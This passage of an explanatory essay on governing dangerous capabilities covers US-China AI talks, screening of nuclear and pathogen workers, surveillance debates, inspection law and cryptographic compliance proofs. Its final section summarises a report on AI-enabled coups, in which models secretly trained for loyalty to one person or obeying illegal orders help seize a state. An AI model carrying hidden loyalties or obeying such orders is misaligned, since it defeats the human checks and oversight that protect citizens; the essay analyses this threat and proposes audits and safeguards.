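Alexander himself also warns that a government could adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power, such as the ban on open-weight models, and skip the parts that disperse it, such as open research. Supporters of open models therefore have good reason to insist that the same law include both.

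According to Rodriguez and Cox, the plan's authors see a 5% to 20% chance that something like it will happen. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it does, there is roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, though he considers every alternative worse.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The American and Chinese governments are far from adopting any of these plans. They held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023 near San Francisco. When officials met again in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side treated American fears about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times. That November, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed until the spring of 2026, when the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

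After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November. Quotations in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show that the White House text refers to "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text refers to AI throughout.

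On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported a speech in which the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries now had an AI dialogue and were setting up the channel for it. He also expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. The article mentions no limit on what either country may build and no right to inspect the other's data centres.

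Even the warning channel needs rules that neither country has finished writing. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to require a warning. He suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would probably trigger one. Many such break-ins would not have to be reported under the American state laws, so Washington might have nothing to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

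## Can powerful individuals be monitored, and who monitors the monitors?

A company or government may hold a dangerous capability, but individuals open the vault, copy the model file or give the order. The United States already monitors some workers because of what they can access, with one programme for people who work with nuclear weapons and another for people who handle the most dangerous pathogens. Neither programme examines the people at the top in the way it examines these workers.

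### Workers with access to bombs and pathogens

The Human Reliability Program (HRP) covers people with access to nuclear explosives or to the most closely guarded quantities of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, as well as people who know the weak points in the protection of nuclear shipments. According to the Department of Energy's *What Is the HRP?*, a manager who wants to add another kind of job to the program must first look for physical or administrative controls that would make its vetting unnecessary. This order is sensible because less depends on any one person's character when nobody can open a vault alone.

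The pathogen programme covers "Tier 1" agents, the listed pathogens and toxins with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, including anthrax. The government checks each person against its databases, and the laboratory then makes its own assessment.

| | Nuclear weapons and materials | Tier 1 pathogens and toxins |
|---|---|---|
| **What is examined** | Security file, supervisor's review, physical and mental health, drug and alcohol use | Criminal record, immigration status, drug use and terrorist links, then whatever else the laboratory chooses, such as references and work history |
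| **How often** | Every 12 months, with at least one random drug test and one random alcohol test in that time | A federal check at least every three years, and continuing checks by the laboratory |
| **Consequence of a concern** | Immediate removal from the work, then reinstatement, further treatment or loss of certification | Immediate loss of access for anyone in a prohibited category, and the laboratory's judgement in other cases |

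Nuclear workers give up a good deal of privacy. A worker whose breath test shows an alcohol concentration of 0.02, a quarter of the usual American drink-driving limit, goes home for 24 hours. Anyone who takes five consecutive days of sick leave must see a designated doctor or psychologist before returning. Workers must also report colleagues who seem unusually moody, hostile or careless with money. A supervisor who reasonably believes a worker is unreliable must bar that worker from the work area, even under escort, and give written reasons within 24 hours.

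Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for HRP certification*, officials must resolve any doubt about a worker against the worker. A criminal court resolves doubt in the defendant's favour, but it can send people to prison, while removal under the HRP is not in itself a reason to stop someone's pay. The Department of Energy also lets a worker who loses certification ask for a hearing and bring a lawyer.

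Laboratories have more freedom. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* recommends weighing the "whole person", including good work since a past offence, and leaves drug tests and credit checks optional. The program's *FAQ* explains that federal inspectors read a laboratory's security plan and records, interview staff, and check whether the laboratory has enrolled and trained everyone involved. Their main task is to check that the laboratory monitors its staff, not to monitor the staff directly.

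### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had acted alone. He died of a drug overdose in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. The National Research Council reviewed the science at the FBI's request and found that the spores could have come from a flask at his laboratory, but that the scientific evidence alone could not prove it.

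A court-authorised panel made up mostly of psychiatrists said Ivins should not have been working with anthrax, regardless of who sent the letters. CBS News' *Panel* reports that he had a long psychiatric history when the laboratory hired him in 1980. He left it off his yearly medical forms, but he gave investigators the name of a psychiatrist he had seen and signed waivers that let them read his records. Nobody interviewed the psychiatrist or read the records. In his final months at the laboratory, colleagues saw him deteriorate and noticed a black eye from a drunken fall, but did not report what they saw.

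The problem persisted after the attacks. In April 2002 Ivins admitted to investigators that he had secretly tested for spores outside the sealed rooms and had bleached contaminated areas himself (Berger, Roderick and colleagues, *Bridging Science and Security for Biological Research*, 2014). The laboratory's rules required him to leave both jobs to its safety office. The Army still gave him a security clearance in September 2004. He did not lose access to the strain used in the letters until November 2007, after the FBI had searched his house. Four months later he lost access to all the laboratories.

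A stricter psychological test would probably do little to help. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) notes that no member of the panel believed a profile of a bioterrorist exists. Suppose that one of 10,000 laboratory workers is planning an attack, and that a test flags 90% of dangerous people and 5% of harmless ones. It would probably flag the dangerous worker, but also about 500 harmless ones. The laboratories would have to remove those 500 harmless workers or ignore nearly all the positive results.

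Berger and colleagues, who wrote up a meeting of scientists and security officials, add that such tests may drive away people who don't want an employer to see their medical history. Traits that worry a security officer can also make a researcher inventive. In Ivins's case, investigators could have learned far more by calling the psychiatrist he named.

Colleagues may also speak up more readily if doing so won't end someone's career. The Federal Select Agent Program encourages laboratories to let staff opt out of dangerous work temporarily, for example during a long illness, without reporting it to the government. In terms of the earlier incentive model, staff then have less to lose by admitting a problem.

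### The people above the staff

These programmes cover people with access to a dangerous resource, so they mostly miss those who control it without handling it. Pathogen rules are a partial exception. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, anyone who owns or controls a registered private laboratory must pass a federal security check, although the owners of government laboratories and public accredited universities are exempt. This is a database check, far less thorough than a nuclear technician's yearly examination. None of the four AI laws described earlier requires even a database check on a developer's executives, though New York and Illinois will require large developers to disclose their owners.

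The largest gap in monitoring is at the top of government. The American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent, and never has to pass the tests required of the people who maintain the warheads. Someone with a felony conviction can serve as president but not as a technician handling live anthrax. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major who was training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him.

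A good reason to treat elected leaders differently is that an agency with the power to declare a president unfit could overturn an election. In *Chandler v. Miller* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a Georgia law that made candidates for state office take a drug test. The court saw no evidence of a drug problem among candidates, who already work under intense public scrutiny. The Constitution lets the vice president and a majority of the cabinet suspend a president who is unable to do the job, but the president chose nearly all of them.

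Heads of AI companies aren't elected, so this objection doesn't apply to them. British banks already need regulators to approve their senior managers as fit for their posts, and a licensing law for AI could require the same. But psychological screening achieves little, so recording what executives do with the capability would be more useful. A company could log every use, including the founder's, of any unreleased model with its safeguards switched off, and send the log to someone the founder can't dismiss.

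### Watching everyone

Bostrom considers a much broader design, for the case in which ordinary people could cause mass destruction with ordinary materials. In his "high-tech panopticon", everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones facing every direction. Software would interpret the recordings in real time and flag suspicious activity to an officer, who would receive the feed and could question the wearer or send a response team. The system would blur images and hide identities until an officer needed them.

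He suggests that this could become affordable and gives a figure of $140 per person a year, which comes to about $1.1 trillion for eight billion people. The larger difficulty is the number of mistakes. If the software wrongly flagged only one person in 100,000 each day, officers would face 80,000 false alarms, and a real attacker might need just a few minutes.

Bostrom doesn't recommend building the panopticon now, and he accepts that a despot could use it to stay in power permanently. His argument depends on something like "easy nukes" being possible, and it is much weaker for dangers that still require scarce materials or thousands of chips.

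### Letting the public watch back

The science-fiction writer and physicist David Brin accepts that surveillance will spread and wants it to run in both directions. In his 1997 book *The Transparent Society*, he argued that citizens should be able to watch the police if the police can watch them.

In *Privacy and Power*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objects that exposing two unequal parties equally does not make them equal. He gives the example of a police officer who asks a passer-by for identification. With the name, the officer can search databases, open a police record or add the person to a watch list. The passer-by can ask for the officer's name in return, but can't do anything comparable with it.

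Schneier suggests treating a person's existing power as an exponent that determines how much new information is worth to them. If a citizen has an exponent of 1 and an officer an exponent of 2, and each learns ten facts about the other, the citizen gains 10^1, or 10, and the officer gains 10^2, or 100. The citizen ends up further behind even though both learned the same amount. He concludes that openness is generally good when it applies to government and bad when the government forces it on ordinary people.

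Brin's *In Defense of a Transparent Society* answers that power multiplies the value of secrets in the same way, so if both sides keep ten things hidden, the powerful side again gains more. He would deal with unequal power by setting elites against each other, as regulators and company bosses already are, and by letting citizens pool their influence in campaign groups. He also asks who would decide which people count as a dangerous elite. If elites write the definition, they can exempt themselves, and he challenges Schneier to name a case in which an elite let anyone take away its ability to watch others.

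Brin and Schneier agree more than they seem to, since both want people to be able to record officials and hold them to account. Schneier's essay describes Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old murder suspect who secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective denied under oath that he had questioned Crespo. The recording got Crespo a better plea deal, and prosecutors charged the detective with perjury. Brin and Schneier disagree about whether the public can have this kind of oversight without being equally exposed in return.

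Schneier is right about single encounters, and Brin has the better argument about definitions. A capability threshold partly answers Brin's argument, because a law can apply to "anyone who controls more than this quantity" without an official choosing whom it covers. Holders will still lobby over where the threshold is set.

Publicity has another weakness that affects both positions. McCluskey's *Comments on David Brin's book The Transparent Society* observes that some corrupt influence survives exposure. Campaign donors who want import quotas on sugar can give money openly, because each voter loses too little from the quotas to vote differently. An AI company that openly weakens its safety policy may likewise lose few customers.

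### Watching only the holders

Under targeted monitoring, an authority watches only the minority of people above a threshold. It has to find them first, and searching everyone to do so would recreate Bostrom's panopticon.

The usual solution is to make sellers report large transactions. American banks must tell the Treasury about cash transactions of more than $10,000, and chip registration would work in a similar way. Someone who buys a laptop would never appear in the authority's files. But a buyer can stay under the reporting threshold by splitting a large purchase into small ones. Detecting this requires keeping and linking records of small purchases, including those made by many innocent people.

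Whether the monitoring is targeted therefore depends heavily on who keeps the records. If sellers keep them and an authority may search only for linked purchases that exceed the limit, officials learn little about anyone else. If every sale goes into a government database, officials have records on every buyer, including those who stay within the limit.

Sales records won't reveal a person whose dangerous capability is knowledge or a stolen file. An employer can limit what staff take with them when they leave, but not reliably. Berger and colleagues describe a researcher who left a Canadian laboratory with 22 vials of Ebola genes because he didn't want to start his work again in his next job. Border inspectors found the vials wrapped in foil inside a glove, but they could not have found the same genetic sequences in his memory or on an encrypted drive.

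### Tagging dangerous technology

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has sketched a way to control powerful objects without watching their owners. He calls a technology "basic" if it was available in 2016 and "advanced" if it came later. People would have complete freedom with basic technology and considerable freedom with the advanced kind. The aim is to stop attackers from using advanced technology that law-abiding people have developed.

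Every advanced object would be "tagged", a deliberately loose term, and the tags would have three properties:

1. Anything advanced that law-abiding people make, even in part, is tagged.
2. Anything made with a tagged object is tagged too.
3. No tagged object is much more useful to someone who wants to destroy than to anyone else.

An attacker would then be little better off than in 2016. To get an untagged advanced weapon, a group would have to develop the technology separately, using only basic tools. Christiano thinks that would take more coordination than terrorist groups can manage.

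In the crudest version, being tagged means being under the control of a government agency. A company that builds an advanced machine hands it over to the agency and gets a title to it. The title-holder tells the agency what to do with the machine, and the agency obeys unless the use would be destructive or would threaten the agency's monopoly. If the machine runs in a factory, the agency has to defend the factory, and the title-holder pays for the guards.

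Christiano himself finds this version problematic, above all because it gives the agency an objectionable amount of power. It could also make advanced technology expensive to use, and it works only while the agency can understand title-holders' requests. A title-holder might, for example, request a series of harmless-looking chemical steps that together produce a weapon. Christiano hopes AI could help, for instance by automating the agency's work so that a democratic process controls it directly, with fewer officials in between. Designers could also make some objects incapable of doing much damage, and the agency would not need to hold those.

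AI companies already run something like a small tagging scheme. When a model stays on the company's servers, customers can tell it what to do but never possess it, and the company refuses destructive requests. The scheme's weakness is that a customer can use the model to learn a method and then apply it with untagged equipment, and no agency can tag what someone has learned.

### What inspectors may lawfully demand

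The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, so inspectors normally need a warrant or the owner's consent. The Supreme Court has made an exception for closely regulated businesses. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police had searched a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The court upheld the search and set three conditions for such inspections:

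- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the business.
- Inspections without a warrant are necessary to make the rules work.
- The law itself limits when inspectors may come and what they may look at, so that owners know what to expect.

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the court declined to extend the exception to hotels. The city required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, and an owner who refused could be arrested on the spot. The court ruled, by five votes to four, that hotels must have a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. It had recognised only four closely regulated industries: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. It said that running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to public welfare.

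An AI developer would probably argue that its industry has no long history of close regulation, but in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) the court refused to make the length of regulation the only test, because new and dangerous industries such as nuclear power could then never qualify. If Congress wrote a detailed licensing law for the most capable models, the government would have a reasonable chance of meeting the *Burger* conditions. Without such a law, an inspector who turned up at a data centre would be in much the same position as the police in Los Angeles.

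Inspections would still be possible if that argument failed. Inspectors can get an administrative warrant without evidence of wrongdoing if they show that they chose the site under a neutral plan. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the owner, so the inspection can still be a surprise. These rules apply to workplaces, though, and an executive's home and private telephone have much stronger protection. The law, like the evidence on screening, therefore supports monitoring the capability rather than the person's private life.

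European law also limits how widely a government can publish what it learns. From 2018 an EU directive required member states to let anyone look up the people who ultimately own or control a company, typically those with more than 25% of it. One owner in Luxembourg argued that this exposed him to a risk of kidnapping. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the requirement because it seriously interfered with privacy and went beyond what was strictly necessary. Authorities kept their access, and the court accepted that journalists and campaigners against money laundering have a legitimate interest in the information. In Europe, a register of everyone who controls a dangerous capability would face the same objection if it were open to the public rather than only to regulators.

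### Two dangers of disclosure

Requiring a holder to disclose more can spread the capability. A thief could use a list of laboratories that keep a pathogen to find it, and a full description of how a company found a dangerous ability in its model may help someone else produce it.

People who receive the information can also be tempted to misuse it. In 2013 the inspector general of the National Security Agency, the American electronic surveillance service, told a senator that he had confirmed 12 cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused their powers. Several had spied on partners or former partners. Governments also misuse monitoring. In 1999 American officials told newspapers that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security forces. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports gave other governments a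 reason to distrust the next inspectorate.

Letting fewer people see the information slows its spread, but it also leaves fewer people able to notice if an overseer misuses it.

### Showing less to fewer people

One remedy is tiered access. The public might learn that a developer's model has reached a threshold and which safeguards apply, an accredited auditor might see the test results, and a few cleared specialists might see the dangerous details. Tiered access needs more preparation than it seems to. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to leave key details out of papers on experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. Officials were supposed to pass the details to scientists who needed them, but no workable system for doing so existed, and in 2012 both papers appeared in full.

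Cryptography can sometimes let a holder prove that it has obeyed a rule while revealing nothing else. Suppose a developer wants to show that its training jobs together stayed below a cap, without disclosing the size of any one job. For each job it publishes a sealed number

C = g^m × h^r

Here g and h are fixed public numbers, m is the size of the job, and r is a random number that hides m. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a very large prime, so nobody can work backwards from C to m. If an inspector multiplies two sealed numbers, the result is

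g^(m₁ + m₂) × h^(r₁ + r₂)

which is a sealed version of the total. The developer can then give a further proof, called a range proof, that the total is below the cap. The inspector never learns m₁, m₂ or the total.

The proof guarantees only that the arithmetic is correct. If the developer leaves out a job, the sealed numbers will still add up, so inspectors need a physical check that every job is listed. The method suits a cap on operations much better than a rule such as "the model must not help with weapons", which nobody can write as a sum.

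### Dividing the authority

Overseers can also watch one another. Suppose three officials control a dangerous switch. Each has a 10% chance of agreeing to an improper use and a 10% chance of refusing a proper one, independently of the others.

| Who must agree | Chance that an improper use goes ahead | Chance that a proper use fails |
|---|---|---|
| One official acting alone | 10% | 10% |
| Any two of the three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
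| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Requiring all three officials to approve is right when wrongful use would be much worse than delay, as with launching a weapon. For an emergency shutdown, where delay is the greater danger, requiring two of the three may be better. These figures assume that the officials decide independently. If one president appoints all three, they may agree to the same improper request, and the group could provide little more protection than a single official.

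Whistleblowers matter most when formal overseers fail. The staff who help carry out a misuse are usually the best placed to see it. California's SB 53 protects some of them, but an engineer is still safer reporting to the attorney general than to an outside evaluator. Protection also has to cover people who had good reason for concern but were mistaken, because otherwise staff will wait for proof. Ivins's colleagues had no proof, but a report from any of them might have got him help.

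### When the holder is a government

A government that inspects everyone else may itself be the most dangerous holder of these capabilities. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a state.

They start from the premise that anyone who wants to seize power has always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to process paperwork, and these people can refuse. Suppose an illegal order needs 20 people, each with a 90% chance of complying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 comply is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If AI systems that always obey replace 18 of them, the chance rises to 0.9^2, or 81%. Real soldiers copy each other, so the 12% figure is too low in some crises and too high in others, but replacing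 people with obedient machines removes a check either way.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which this could happen:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state puts AI systems into the army and civil service that obey that person above the law.
- **Secret loyalty.** Somebody at an AI company trains its models to serve them covertly, and the models keep that loyalty after a government has installed them.
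- **Exclusive access.** A few people have the only models good enough to plan a takeover, run cyberattacks or design weapons.

Nobody has carried out such a coup, and a plotter would still need control of buildings, weapons and communications. But the argument requires only AI that is good and obedient enough to replace the people who might refuse, not superintelligence. Strict caps or licences that leave one government-supervised project with the best models may reduce the risk from terrorists but make exclusive access more likely.

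The report's remedies apply the same duties to governments as to companies. Developers and governments would have rules against their AI systems helping anyone take power illegally, and outside auditors would look for secret loyalties. Several bodies would have access to the most capable models, so that a legislature or a court could check how an executive agency is using its models. Military AI would have to follow the law even against a commander's orders. These measures seem worth adopting early, since a leader who already commands an obedient AI army has little reason to accept them.

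Somebody still has to enforce those rules against the leader. American agencies have inspectors general for this purpose, but in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them. Eight sued, and that September a federal judge ruled that their dismissals were illegal but did not reinstate them. The head of GAO, the auditor that examined the chemical programme, is more secure, with a 15-year term and a removal process that only Congress can start. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that because Congress has that power, the office can't be given the job of executing the law. GAO could investigate how the president's staff use AI and report to Congress, but it couldn't order them to stop.
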